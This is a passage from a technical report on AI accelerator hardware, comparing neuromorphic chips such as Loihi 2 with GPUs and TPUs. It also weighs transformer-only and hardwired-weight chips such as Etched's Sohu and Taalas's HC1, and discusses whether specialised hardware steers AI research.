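Batching lets a TPU read the weights once for many inputs. It saves little on a neuromorphic chip, where the weights already sit beside the arithmetic circuits and each input in the batch needs its own copy of every neuron's state. Intel presents the lack of batching as an advantage for video and other live data, since an input need not wait for others. For a service with many simultaneous users, the comparison favours dense chips more. In Yan and colleagues' model of a typical spiking network, messages could travel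 an average of up to 0.46 hops between cores before the dense network used less energy. With batches of 64, the limit fell to 0.05 hops.

Large models are harder to run because every weight must be stored in some core's memory. Abreu and colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million weights, each of them zero, a constant or the negative of that constant, and one of its blocks filled all 120 cores available to them on a chip. At 120 million synapses per chip, a model with 70 billion weights would need at least 580 chips, half the number in Hala Point. With 8-bit weights, the same model fits on one Ironwood chip and leaves more than 100 GB of memory free.

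Loihi 2 can skip weights that are zero, which reduces computation but not necessarily memory use. About 35% of the weights in Abreu and colleagues' model were zero, but storing only the nonzero weights and their positions would have taken about 7.5 times as much memory as storing the full matrix, because each weight takes so little memory compared with its position.

Attention is also poorly suited to neuromorphic chips, because their synapses hold fixed weights and attention multiplies two matrices that both change with the input. Abreu and colleagues chose a model that replaces attention with a recurrent layer, whose fixed-size state fits in the neurons' memory.

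### Training

Developers train ordinary networks with gradients, but spikes prevent the usual gradient calculation from working. In the worked example, V was 0.85 at step 3 and the threshold was 1. Raising the weight of input B from 0.7 to 0.71 would lift V to 0.86, and the unit would still not spike. The derivative of the output is therefore zero, so training would leave the weight unchanged. The derivative is zero almost everywhere, and it does not exist exactly at the threshold.

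The usual remedy is a surrogate gradient. The network runs forward with real spikes, but in the backward pass the software replaces the derivative of the jump with that of a smoother function. Hubara and colleagues used this method for networks with on-or-off activations. Their substitute derivative is 1 when the unit's input is within 1 of the switching point and 0 otherwise. In the example, it is 1 at step 3, so training can strengthen B's connection if an earlier spike would have reduced the error.

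Because V carries over from step to step, the software must also trace errors back through time, so it must store the network's states at every step. *A Comprehensive Review of Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the memory needed grows with the length of the window, which limits this method to short windows. A window of 100 steps needs roughly 100 times the storage of a single pass. Developers normally do this training on GPUs, which gain little when units don't spike.

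Developers can instead train an ordinary network and convert it to a spiking one. If a neuron has no leak and resets by subtracting the threshold from its membrane potential V instead of returning V to zero, its number of output spikes equals the weighted sum of its input spikes divided by the threshold, rounded down. For example, a sum of 3.7 and a threshold of 1 give three spikes. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that accurate conversion has usually required many time steps, which increase the energy used each time the network runs.

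Loihi chips can also adjust weights while they run, using a learning engine in each core. *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024) explains that the engine's rules can use only information available at the synapse, such as when the neurons on either side fired. A typical rule strengthens a connection if the input spiked just before the output and weakens it if the input spiked just after. Rules on both generations of the chip can also use a third signal, such as a reward, and on Loihi 2 developers can direct this signal to individual neurons. Such rules need no stored history of the whole network, so they suit a device that has to adapt to its surroundings. Training a deep network requires carrying an error from the output back through many layers, which these rules do not do by themselves.

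## What neuromorphic chips have been measured to run cheaply

The previous section estimated that a neuromorphic chip saves energy when its inputs are mostly silent and arrive one at a time. Published measurements largely support this. The savings are largest on small jobs of this kind, modest on a small language model, and absent when a GPU can process a lot of text at once.

### Always-on sensing

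Each pixel in an event camera sends data only when its brightness changes, so a still scene produces almost no data. An ordinary camera sends complete frames at a fixed rate. At 30 frames a second, even a 128×128 sensor sends almost 500,000 pixel values a second, whether or not anything moves. SynSense's Speck chip combines an event camera with a spiking processor. In *Spike-driven Large Language Model*, Xu and colleagues report that it uses about 0.42 milliwatts at rest and 0.7 to 15 milliwatts on typical vision tasks.

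A 15 watt-hour battery, about the size of a phone's, could run the chip at 15 milliwatts for six weeks. It would last much longer in a sensor that watches a doorway. If something moves 1% of the time and the chip draws 15 milliwatts only then, its average power is about 0.57 milliwatts, and it uses nearly three-quarters of the energy while resting. For this kind of job, low resting power matters more than efficient arithmetic. The figures don't include a comparison with a conventional low-power chip on the same task, so it is unclear how much of the saving is due to spikes.

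Listening for a spoken keyword is a similar task, because the microphone mostly picks up silence or background noise. Abreu and colleagues cite signal-processing tests, including audio, in which Loihi 2 was orders of magnitude faster and more efficient than the best alternatives.

### Learning to balance a pole

A controller also reads a few sensor values at a time and has to respond at once. Nesbit, Michel and colleagues (2026), in *All On-Board*, used a standard exercise called CartPole, in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Their program learns by Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. It keeps a table Q with one number for each combination of situation and action, which estimates the future reward from taking that action. After each push, it corrects the number it has just used:

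$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\big[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here s is the old situation, a the push, r the reward and s′ the new situation. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and γ, here 0.99, slightly discounts later rewards. The table has only 144 entries, one for each of the two push directions at each of 72 combinations of pole angle and speed. Loihi 2 stores them as 8-bit synapse weights and adjusts them with its learning engine. A single programmable neuron simulates the cart and pole, so the whole loop runs on the chip.

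Nesbit and colleagues ran the same algorithm on an Intel laptop processor and report that Loihi 2 was over 1,000 times as energy-efficient. That ratio covers only dynamic energy, the extra energy a chip uses while it computes. The advantage shrinks as more of the machine is counted:

| What the comparison counts, in training | Loihi 2 (microjoules per action) | Laptop processor (microjoules per action) | Ratio |
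|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic energy only | 1.32 | 1,948 | 1,476 |
| All energy, but only Loihi 2's neuromorphic cores | 14.25 | 7,024 | 493 |
| All energy, whole Loihi 2 board | 104.75 | 7,024 | 67 |

Conventional processor cores that did almost none of the computing used 1.56 of the board's 1.80 watts. The laptop processor was also a weak baseline. It took 163 microseconds, or about 360,000 clock cycles, for each update, which needs perhaps a hundred arithmetic operations. Software overhead probably took most of that time.

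Loihi 2 also learned less reliably. At best, 36% of its training runs produced a program that solved the task, compared with 62% on the laptop. Nesbit and colleagues blame the chip's 24-bit fixed-point numbers, rough approximations of sine and cosine, and simpler random number generator. Loihi 2 reached its best success rate after 50,000 updates and the laptop after 90,000, so the whole board still used about 70 times less energy per successful program.

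The CartPole experiment on Loihi 2 did not include a direct comparison with a GPU. A fair one would have needed a version of CartPole that runs entirely on the GPU and the same integer arithmetic, both of which the researchers would have had to write from scratch. They also doubted that a GPU could run such a small step-by-step problem efficiently. With existing software, an Nvidia V100S used about 1,000 times as much energy as Loihi 2 and took about ten times as long, but they offered this only as an example of how poorly the standard libraries suit the task.

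The chip performs over 17,000 updates a second, while a quadcopter's controller needs 100 to 1,000. Nesbit and colleagues suggest drones as a more realistic test, since CartPole is too easy to show much about practical control.

### Simulating a worm's nervous system

Loihi 2 does very well at simulating networks of nerve cells, which inspired its design. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) compares it with NEURON, a standard simulator, running on an Nvidia Jetson board. Loihi 2 ran the worm's network 514 to 1,211 times as fast and used 0.05 to 0.1% of the energy. The advantage grew with the size of the simulation, because Loihi 2's running time rose by less than 6% from the smallest version to the full one. The worm has only 302 neurons, though, and the chip has room for a million, so the running time would probably rise faster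 on a network that filled it.

### A language model without matrix multiplications

In 2025 Abreu and colleagues, two of whom worked at Intel Labs, put a modern language model on Loihi 2 for the first time. It is the recurrent model with 370 million weights from the previous section. Its weights take only three values, so the chip can add, subtract or skip each input instead of multiplying. The team put each of the model's 24 blocks on its own chip.

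They compared it with two transformers on the Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia GPU board that draws at most 15 watts. Every system served one user at a time. The ranges cover texts of 500 to 16,000 tokens.

| | Loihi 2, 370 million weights | Jetson, Alireo, 400 million weights | Jetson, Qwen2.5, 500 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating: tokens a second | 41.5 | 12.8–15.2 | 12.6–15.4 |
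| Generating: millijoules per token | 405 | 719–1,200 | 785–1,200 |
| Reading a prompt: tokens a second | 6,632 | 849–3,153 | 627–3,861 |
| Reading a prompt: millijoules per token | 3.7 | 6.8–11.7 | 4.4–17.9 |
| Average score on six language tests | 39.8% | | 51.1% |

Abreu and colleagues report that Loihi 2 generated text about three times as fast as Qwen2.5 on the Jetson and used about half the energy per token. Its speed does not depend on the length of the text, because the recurrent layer's state has a fixed size. Its advantage in processing prompts depends on their length. On an 8,000-token prompt, it was 1.7 times as fast and used only 16% less energy.

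The 24 chips drew about 17 watts while generating, more than the Jetson's 10 to 15, so the whole saving came from finishing sooner.

Abreu and colleagues call the results preliminary. Their software was not fully optimised, and they left out the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back. The output layer alone would need seven more chips. If those each drew as much power as the others, energy use would rise from 405 to about 520 millijoules per token, still below the Jetson's.

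The Jetson could probably do better too. It ran both models in 16-bit floating point, and storing the weights in 8 or 4 bits would have cut its memory traffic. The software also probably made poor use of the hardware. Qwen2.5 has about 1 GB of weights in 16-bit format, so 14 tokens a second means reading only about 14 GB of weights a second, less than half what the first TPU's memory could deliver in 2015.

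The models also differ in quality. Alireo was left out of the tests because its developer trained it on Italian. Random guessing would score about 33%. The Loihi 2 model scored 6 or 7 points above that, and Qwen2.5 scored 18 points above. Qwen2.5 has 35% more weights, but most of the gap probably comes from its training, since a transformer with 370 million weights, trained like the Loihi 2 model, scored 41.1%. Abreu and colleagues measured quality in a GPU simulation that used the chip's number formats, after checking that the chip's outputs closely matched the simulation's.

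They also ran their own model on an Nvidia H100. The results for reading prompts show how much the comparison depends on the amount of work available:

| Prompt length | Loihi 2 (millijoules per token) | H100 (millijoules per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| 4,000 tokens | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| 16,000 tokens | 3.7 | 0.9 |

Loihi 2 uses less energy than the H100 on short prompts, but on the longest the H100 uses a quarter as much as Loihi 2. When generating text for one user, the H100 used about 10,000 millijoules per token, 25 times as much as Loihi 2. That comparison is of little use, because the H100 must have spent almost all of its time on something other than moving weights or doing arithmetic. It produced only 22 tokens a second with the transformer of the same size, although reading the model's 740 MB of weights at 3.3 TB a second takes 0.2 milliseconds, which would allow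 over 4,000 tokens a second.

### Larger gains in later papers

Xu and colleagues write that language models on Loihi 2 have achieved up to ten times lower energy use and four times the throughput of edge GPUs. They take those figures from *Scalable MatMul-free Language Modeling* (2024), the paper that introduced the model. Its Loihi 2 tests date from January 2025, like those of Abreu and colleagues, and concern the same model on the same chips. The difference lies in how the two papers get from one chip to 24:

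| | Tokens a second | Millijoules per token |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from one chip, ignoring traffic between chips | 71.3 | 59 |
| The same estimate, made 20% worse to allow for that traffic | 59.4 | 70.8 |
| Measured on 24 chips | 41.5 | 405 |

*Scalable MatMul-free Language Modeling* bases its headline claim on the middle row, but the measured energy is almost six times as high. Abreu and colleagues expected further optimisation to bring the 24-chip system close to the one-chip estimate. Until someone measures that, the evidence supports only three times the throughput at half the energy.

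In *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026) started from the measured figure of 405 millijoules. Before every multiplication by weights, they added a gate that sets an activation to zero if it lies within a learned distance of zero. Further training with a penalty on nonzero activations removed 80% of the model's MACs, not counting the output layer. The model's average score on four language tests fell from 41.9% to 39.7%, a loss of about a fifth of its margin over random guessing.

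They did not run the sparse model on Loihi 2. They projected its speed from the dense model's:

$$f_{\text{sparse}}=f_{\text{dense}}\times\frac{1}{0.8+0.2\,\rho}\times\frac{1}{r}$$

Here r is the share of MACs that remain, and ρ is the share of nonzero activations sent between chips. For generating text, r is 0.20 and ρ is 0.67, which gives a projected speed of 224 tokens a second, 5.4 times higher. Richter and colleagues assume constant power, so the projected energy falls by the same factor, to 75 millijoules per token.

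The formula assumes that a block's running time falls in proportion to its MACs, but the chip also has to update neurons and synchronise its cores. *A Compute and Communication Runtime Model for Loihi 2* (2026) fits a roofline model with several limits to measurements on the chip. In any roofline model, removing MACs no longer shortens the running time once another limit sets it, so the real gain is likely to be below 5.4.

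Richter and colleagues also claim up to 37 times the throughput and 16 times the energy efficiency of a transformer on an edge GPU. Those ratios are for processing 500-token prompts, where the Jetson is slowest. With 8,000-token prompts, the same projection gives 6 times the throughput and 4 times the energy efficiency of Qwen2.5. For text generation, it gives about 15 times the throughput and 10 to 12 times the energy efficiency.

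### Spiking language models and estimated energy

Other recent work converts much larger models to spikes but does not run them on neuromorphic chips. Xu and colleagues turned models such as Llama 2 7B into a spiking form called SDLLM. They round each activation to a small integer and spread it over eight time steps as spikes of 1 or −1. The spiking Llama averaged 66.4% on six language tests, compared with 70.4% for the original and 59.7% for a version with ordinary 4-bit numbers.

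The SDLLM paper estimates that the model uses 0.67 joules, compared with 3.97 for the 4-bit version. Dividing these by the reported operation counts gives 0.9 picojoules for each spiking operation and 4.6 for each dense one. These are the arithmetic-only figures from the previous section, so the estimate leaves out the energy of reading weights. SDLLM's units fire in an average of 21.6% of the eight steps, or 1.7 spikes per connection. Estimates that include weight reads put the break-even point at 1.0 to 1.6 spikes, so by those estimates this version of SDLLM would save no energy. Setting more activations to zero cuts the average to about one spike in some attention layers, which is close to break-even.

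*Neuromorphic Diffusion Language Models* (2026) accounts for memory traffic, but its speeds and energies are also calculated, using assumed figures for each operation and each bit moved.

*SymbolicLight V2* (2026) reports measurements of a model running on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure, not a neuromorphic chip. The model produced 643 tokens a second while the FPGA card drew 28 watts, or 0.044 joules per token. The paper also gives results for the ROCK 5T, a small single-board computer, but measures its energy at the mains adapter and the FPGA's at the card alone. According to the paper, subtracting idle power does not make the two comparable.

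### Disputes over energy claims

Critics made similar objections before most of these studies appeared. *Is Conventional SNN Really Efficient?* (2023) argues that designers of spiking networks often rely on optimistic projections that ignore the overheads of real hardware, and compare their networks with ordinary ones not tuned for efficiency. It treats a spiking network with T time steps as comparable to an ordinary network with T-bit activations, since both handle T bits per activation. This favours the ordinary network, because T bits can represent far more values than T steps of rate coding. But rate-coded networks rarely saved energy even when Yan and colleagues matched the two by the number of values they can represent.

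*STEP* (2025), a benchmark for spiking transformers, reaches a similar result. A spiking transformer used slightly less energy than a non-spiking one with low-precision numbers when only arithmetic was counted, but more when memory accesses were included. The spiking network has to keep rewriting its neurons' states, while the non-spiking network writes each low-precision activation once.

Researchers in the field accept much of this. *Sustainable AI* (2025), a survey of the mathematics of spiking networks, notes that early comparisons counted only arithmetic, that the number of memory accesses depends heavily on the hardware, and that spiking and ordinary networks need different optimisations. Modelling both on the same hypothetical chip can therefore be unfair to either one. Yan and colleagues' own results partly support this point, since they changed sharply with the assumed energy of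 a message.

The field's main response is a common benchmark, *NeuroBench* (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2023). Yik's co-authors include Mike Davies, who leads Intel's neuromorphic research, and Steve Furber, who designed the original SpiNNaker machine. NeuroBench has separate tracks for algorithms and complete systems. Researchers score algorithms on accuracy, memory use and number of operations, which doesn't require a neuromorphic chip. For complete systems, they measure time and energy. The algorithm scores make it easier to spot a weak baseline, but operation counts leave out the energy used to move data, so only the system measurements can settle an energy claim.

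Few groups can make such measurements. The software that Abreu and colleagues used is open only to members of Intel's research community. *SpikeToken* (2026) describes a spiking method for splitting text into tokens, but the method's energy use could not be measured in November 2026 because the researchers had no access to Loihi 2 or SpiNNaker 2 chips. The paper concludes that neuromorphic hardware is not ready for large language models, because even the largest systems have too few synapses. They do have too few for models with trillions of weights, but not for the 70-billion-weight example in the previous section. *A Compute and Communication Runtime Model for Loihi 2* describes mainstream adoption as slow, partly because developers lack models that predict how fast a program will run before they write it.

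## Chips built for one model family or one model

Every chip described so far can load a new network, though it may run it slowly. Some designers give up part or all of that flexibility by limiting a chip to one family of models, such as transformers, or by building the weights of a single model into its circuits. Either choice makes the chosen work cheaper, but the chip may become less useful when models change.

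### Jouppi's rule

Chip designers have to guess years ahead what models will look like. In his 2024 talk, Jouppi allows at least a year for design, at least a year for deployment and six or more years of service. He says nobody knows what models will look like in two to eight years, except that they will be based on tensor maths (arithmetic on matrices and larger arrays).

The hardwired convolution unit he briefly considered for the first TPU would have suited a much narrower range of workloads. His rule is therefore that the last 10–20% of optimisation is not worth shortening the chip's useful life.

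Arithmetic supports him. Suppose a fully specialised chip saves $100 million a year but is obsolete after one year, while a slightly more general chip saves $80 million a year for six years. The more general chip saves $480 million in total, almost five times as much. Jouppi reasons about memory in the same way. Leaving out memory is one of the easiest ways to make a chip cheaper, but models keep growing, and he thinks the longer useful life more than repays the cost of adequate memory.

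The rule is persuasive when specialisation gains 10 or 20%. The companies that have ignored it expect to gain ten times or more.

### Transformers only

Etched, an American startup founded in 2022, bet that transformers would take over AI. When it launched its Sohu chip, Etched wrote that Sohu could not run the recommendation models behind Instagram's ads, the protein-folding model AlphaFold 2, older image generators, or any convolutional or recurrent network. In return for this specialisation, it claimed that Sohu could produce more than 500,000 tokens a second on Llama 70B and was ten times faster and cheaper than Nvidia's B200. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, so that speed requires about 70,000 trillion operations a second, which is the combined 8-bit peak of about 15 Ironwood chips.

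Removing support for other networks seems unlikely to produce a gain of that size over a TPU. Control circuits took up 2% of the first TPU's area, and the SparseCores for recommendation models take up about 5% of a TPU v4. The large matrices in transformers also fill systolic arrays well. A GPU has more general-purpose circuitry to remove, but most of a tenfold gain would still have to come from elsewhere, such as a better balance between arithmetic and memory.

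*AI chip start-up Etched raises $700m at $21bn valuation* describes two main features of Etched's recent technology, a pool of memory that a whole cluster shares and low-voltage operation. Neither depends on the model being a transformer. According to the research firm Sacra, the chips run at less than half the voltage of typical AI chips. Halving the voltage cuts the energy of each switch to a quarter. Transistors also switch more slowly at low voltage, so the chip needs more of them working at once to reach the same speed.

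Etched shipped its first rack in July 2026, so the Sohu figures it had published about two years earlier were projections. The customer was the trading firm Jane Street, which had tested the hardware and then led the $700 million funding round (*AI chip start-up Etched raises $700m at $21bn valuation*, 2026). Etched also had more than $1 billion in customer contracts. *Etched draws funding offers at over $40 billion valuation* (Mullick, 2026) reports that by October investors were offering money at a valuation of $40 billion to $50 billion. Jane Street's purchase suggests that the hardware works, but the firm is also an investor, and neither the purchase nor the valuations show the hardware's speed or cost per token.

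A transformer-only chip can switch to a new transformer by loading its weights, but it may be unable to run a model that uses a new kind of layer. Etched's Sohu chip, as the company first described it, might not have run the recurrent-style layers that replace some of the attention in Qwen3.5 and Nemotron 3.

### Weights built into the circuit

A fixed-weight chip removes far more circuitry. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) proposes such a design for laptops and other small devices. An ordinary multiplier has to accept any weight, but a weight known in advance allows a much simpler circuit. Multiplying by 0.375, for example, is the same as adding a quarter of the input to an eighth of it. Dividing a binary number by four or eight only shifts its digits, which takes wires and no transistors, so a single adder replaces the multiplier. A weight of 7 becomes eight times the input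 minus the input, and a weight of zero needs no circuit.

The chip also doesn't have to move weights from memory, which takes most of the energy in a conventional chip serving one user. The KV cache still changes with every token, so Li leaves the cache and the attention calculation to the host computer. For Llama 2 7B, the host and the chip would exchange 832 kB per token. An ordinary laptop connection can carry that, but the laptop's processor is slow at attention. Li expects 10 to 20 tokens a second in practice, compared with nearly 190 if a faster unit calculated attention.

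Li's evidence mixes models of the chip with tests on an FPGA, the reconfigurable kind of chip mentioned earlier:

| Hardwired design compared with a conventional one | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per MAC, against a GPU using 8-bit numbers | 50 times less | Calculation |
| Logic per MAC | 4.85 times less | Model of a custom chip |
| Logic for 64 MACs working in parallel | 1.81 times less | FPGA |
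| Logic for a small network with 16,384 weights | 15 times more | FPGA |

The last row shows that hardwiring takes much more logic, because each weight needs its own circuit. A conventional chip can reuse the same multipliers for one set of weights after another. The hardwired version of the small network needed more than three times the logic available on the FPGA, while the conventional version used a fifth of it.

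The fiftyfold energy saving depends on the GPU's batch size. Li assigns 201 picojoules to each GPU operation, including 160 for fetching the weight from DRAM, and 4 to each operation on the hardwired chip. That assumes the GPU fetches a weight from DRAM for every operation, which is fair for a laptop with one user. In a datacenter, a batch of 100 would cut the DRAM energy to 1.6 picojoules per operation, and the advantage would shrink to about tenfold or less.

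### Taalas's working chip

Taalas, a Toronto startup founded in 2023, has built a fixed-weight chip, the HC1, that runs Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B. According to Taalas, the chip has 53 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres. The model has 8 billion weights, so the whole chip has fewer than seven transistors per weight. Ordinary on-chip memory uses six transistors per bit, so storing the weights at 3 bits each would take 18 transistors per weight for storage alone.

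Taalas measured over 17,000 tokens a second for one user on Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. An Ironwood chip needs at least 1.1 milliseconds to read the model's weights in 8 bits, which limits it to about 920 tokens a second without speculative decoding. Taalas ran the test itself, but also put a public demonstration online. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, found the demonstration so fast that a video would have looked like a screenshot.

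The speed comes with some loss of quality. Taalas describes the model as "aggressively quantized", with a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit weights, and plans to use 4 bits in its next generation. Performance on larger models is still a projection. *Taalas HC1*, by kaitchup, reports a simulated speed of about 12,000 tokens a second per user for DeepSeek R1 across many chips. At HC1's density of 8 billion weights per chip, R1 would need more than 80 chips, which would have to pass data along fast enough to sustain that speed.

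When the model changes, a customer needs new chips. Taalas tries to reduce the work this takes by changing only two of a chip's roughly 100 layers for each new model (falkai, *AI baked into silicon*). It says it can turn a model it has never seen into hardware in two months. Its first product, HC1, took longer, appearing in February 2026 with a model from July 2024. In August, the company had developed a chip for the small Llama model and was still preparing one for larger models (권, 2026, *AMD, AI 추론용 맞춤칩 스타트업 '탈라스' 인수…엔비디아 추격*).

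Small changes don't require a new chip. HC1 supports LoRA adapters, which add a correction to a fixed weight matrix W:

$$y=Wx+B(Ax)$$

A and B are thin matrices that the chip can load as data. If W is 4,096×4,096, it has 16.8 million weights. With 16 rows in A and 16 columns in B, the adapter has 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many. That is enough to adjust a model's style or teach it a narrow task, but not to make a 2024 model as capable as a 2026 one.

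AMD agreed to buy Taalas in August 2026. It completed the purchase on 17 November for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on conditions, according to 박 (2026), in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*. AMD plans to combine the technology with its Instinct GPUs, according to its announcement of the deal (AMD, 2026). The two could be used together for speculative decoding, with the small model that proposes text fixed in Taalas's circuits and the large model that checks it running on the GPUs. The fixed model would then stay useful for longer, because replacing the large model would make the proposals less accurate without making the answers wrong. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, still expects GPUs to keep most of the market because they can adapt to new models.

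### When specialisation pays

A company pays for a chip's design once and collects the savings each time the chip produces a result. Specialising pays when

$$\text{saving per result}\times\text{results per year}\times\text{years of use}>\text{design cost}$$

The saving per result has to allow for the cost of making and running the chips.

The available figures for HC1 are rough. According to falkai, 24 engineers developed it for $30 million. According to kaitchup, it produces tokens for about $0.0075 per million, compared with the $0.10 that Cerebras charged for the same model in February 2026. At a saving of $0.0925 per million tokens, the chip has to produce 324 trillion tokens to repay its development cost. The table spreads that total over Jouppi's two lifetimes, and its last row assumes that the price of the alternative halves every year.

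| Chip's life | Price of the alternative | Tokens needed per year (trillions) | HC1 chips needed at 17,000 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | Constant | 324 | 605 |
| Six years | Constant | 54 | 101 |
| Six years | Halves each year | 190 | 355 |

A longer life cuts the required volume to a sixth only if the saving lasts. In the last row, the saving falls to $0.0425 in the second year and $0.0175 in the third, and by the fifth year the alternative is cheaper than HC1, even though the chip still works in its sixth.

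These figures probably overstate HC1's advantage, because Taalas's cost is compared with a price that includes Cerebras's profit, and tokens from a 3-bit model are counted as equal to tokens from a more precise one. The figures also depend on the chips being busy all day. To recover the design cost within a year, a company would need steady demand for almost 900 billion tokens a day from one small model.

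For chips in consumer devices, the number of units matters more. Li estimates that a set of masks, the stencils that print a chip's layers, costs $2–3 million on an older 28-nanometre process. A chip for a model with 1.1 billion weights costs about $64, and the masks add $250 to that if the company makes 10,000 chips, or $2.50 if it makes a million. The estimate leaves out engineers' pay. It also assumes a chip of 520 square millimetres, although Li calculates an area of 850 with wiring and control circuits included.

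Thompson and Spanuth (2021), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, use similar reasoning to explain why users leave general-purpose chips. Buyers of general-purpose chips benefit from each new generation without paying to design it, so a specialised chip has to stay ahead of those improvements long enough to repay its cost. On Dean's figures, a general-purpose processor improving at the pre-2003 pace would catch up with a chip ten times as fast in about five years, but at the pace he expected in 2019 it would need 66 years. Slower progress therefore makes specialisation worthwhile for smaller markets. Thompson and Spanuth add that each user who leaves reduces the revenue that funds better general-purpose chips, so progress slows further and more users leave.

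The argument works well for the move from CPUs to accelerators but is weaker for the move from accelerators to single-model chips, because GPUs are still improving quickly and attract enormous investment. By kaitchup's figures, HC1 has a thirteenfold lead over Cerebras. Two improvements as large as the fivefold one from GB200 to Vera Rubin racks would erase that lead.

### Cheaper design and more stable models

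AI tools could lower the design cost. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026) argues that AMD is gaining Taalas's two-month design cycle just as AI agents are sharply reducing the cost of starting a new chip. If a follow-up to HC1 cost $3 million instead of $30 million, the volume needed to repay it within a year would fall from 324 trillion tokens to 32 trillion, the output of about 60 chips. A company could then afford to replace the chip every year, so its short life would matter much less.

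Google already uses AI to help design TPUs. According to ServeTheHome, Google said at Hot Chips in August 2026 that AI models had reduced TPU 8t's power use and saved area on parts of both 8t and 8i, which left room for more computing cores. This is evidence that AI improves chips, not that it makes them cheaper to design. Such improvements also help the programmable chips that specialised ones compete with, as do AI agents that write faster kernels for existing TPUs. AI tools favour narrow chips only if they cut design costs faster than they improve general chips, and they do little to reduce the cost of masks.

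Li expects chips to stay useful for longer because model architectures are becoming more stable. That would help a transformer-only chip more than a fixed-weight one. A transformer-only chip could switch from Llama 3 70B to Llama 3.1 70B, for example, by loading new weights. A chip with Llama 3 70B built into its circuits would have been a version behind after three months.

An older model can still be good enough for some products. Li suggests fixed-weight chips for products that change their model every one or two years, such as medical or legal software, and for cars and robots, where energy use matters more than having the newest model. A compromise is to hardwire only the feed-forward layers and keep the weights that produce queries, keys and values in rewritable memory. Li estimates this would keep 70–80% of the energy advantage and allow some retraining, but a model with different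 feed-forward weights would still need a new chip.

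## Whether specialised chips lock research into particular model families

A chip with one model's weights built into its circuits favours that model. GPUs and TPUs may have a similar effect on a much larger scale, because they run some kinds of network far more cheaply than others and nearly all AI research uses them. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that researchers have misjudged ideas because of the hardware available, and will do so more often as chips become more specialised.

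### Hooker's argument

Hooker begins with ideas that came before the machines they needed. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in the 1830s but never built it, partly because he could not make the parts precisely enough, and engineers rediscovered its main ideas about a century later. Neural networks were also delayed. Researchers had convolutional networks and backpropagation, the method that calculates gradients layer by layer, by 1989, but deep networks took decades to win wide acceptance, partly because CPUs were slow at large matrix multiplications. Most of the specialised AI machines of the 1980s ran programs that manipulated logical rules, the dominant approach at the time, and the favoured languages, LISP and Prolog, also suited that approach.

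In the 2000s researchers began to train networks on GPUs, which chipmakers had developed for graphics. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another group did the same task with only two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Hooker argues that specialised chips make unusual ideas more expensive to pursue. When general-purpose processors were improving quickly, every program ran faster, including those for unpopular ideas. An accelerator speeds up only the operations its designers chose. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop. It also needs demand that lasts more than three years, so designers choose operations from models that already make money. Her main recent example is capsule networks, which ran reasonably well on CPUs but badly on GPUs and TPUs.

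If she is right, a good idea can look like a failure. A researcher with an unusual network can afford only a small training run, gets a poor result and gives up, so nobody learns how the network would have performed with as much computing as a transformer gets.

Hooker concedes that nobody can observe how an idea would have done on different hardware, which weakens her argument. Even her best case may have another explanation, since large labelled image collections such as ImageNet (2009) appeared at about the same time as GPU training. The historical examples are also a biased sample, because people remember the neglected ideas that worked once suitable hardware arrived and forget the ones that still failed.

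Even a widely supported idea can wait a long time for hardware that suits it. She expected chips or kernels to catch up within a few generations with networks that have zeros scattered through their weights, because researchers agreed that this kind of compression worked. That prediction has turned out too hopeful. When Lu and colleagues tested earlier methods in 2026 with half the weights set to zero, all of them were still slower on Nvidia's H100 than multiplying the full matrix.

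### Google's workload from 2016 to 2026

The mix of models running on Google's TPUs changed greatly between 2016 and 2026. In 2016, fully connected networks made up 61% of the work and recurrent networks 29%. The transformer paper appeared at a conference in December 2017, and 15 months later transformers made up 21%. According to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, they reached 74% in 2026. By then recurrent networks had fallen below 0.5%, and diffusion models, which typically generate images and video, had overtaken convolutional networks. The 2016 figures are for a serving chip and the 2026 figures are for training chips, so they are not strictly comparable.

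The chips changed much less. Google put TPU v2 into service in 2017, before that conference, and every training TPU since has had the same layout of two large cores, each with matrix units, a vector unit for other arithmetic and on-chip memory that software controls. Later generations mostly added more and bigger units.

TPU v2's layout has lasted for nearly a decade, although sceptics had warned that a chip made for the networks of 2016 would soon be out of date. Google's engineers conclude that the design adapts well, but the record would look the same if their chips had never had to run a successful model that relied on anything other than large dense matrix multiplications. That may be the case, since fully connected networks, transformers and diffusion models all spend most of their arithmetic on these operations. If TPUs made a different kind of model too expensive to develop, it would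 never have appeared in Google's workload.

Convolutional networks are evidence against a simple version of the hardware lottery, because they suited the first TPU best but still lost ground to transformers.

Recurrent networks are a more likely example of a model family displaced by specialised chips. They ran at only 3–4% of the first TPU's peak, and they have almost disappeared. However, each of their steps needs the result of the previous one, which is a handicap on any chip that does many calculations at once. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, lists faster parallel training among the model's advantages, so parallel hardware in general influenced that choice, rather than the TPU's design.

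Google added SparseCores because recommendation models needed fast table lookups as well as matrix multiplication. These models already supported advertising and search. Chip designers are much less likely to set aside chip area for a research idea with no product behind it, as Hooker's argument implies.

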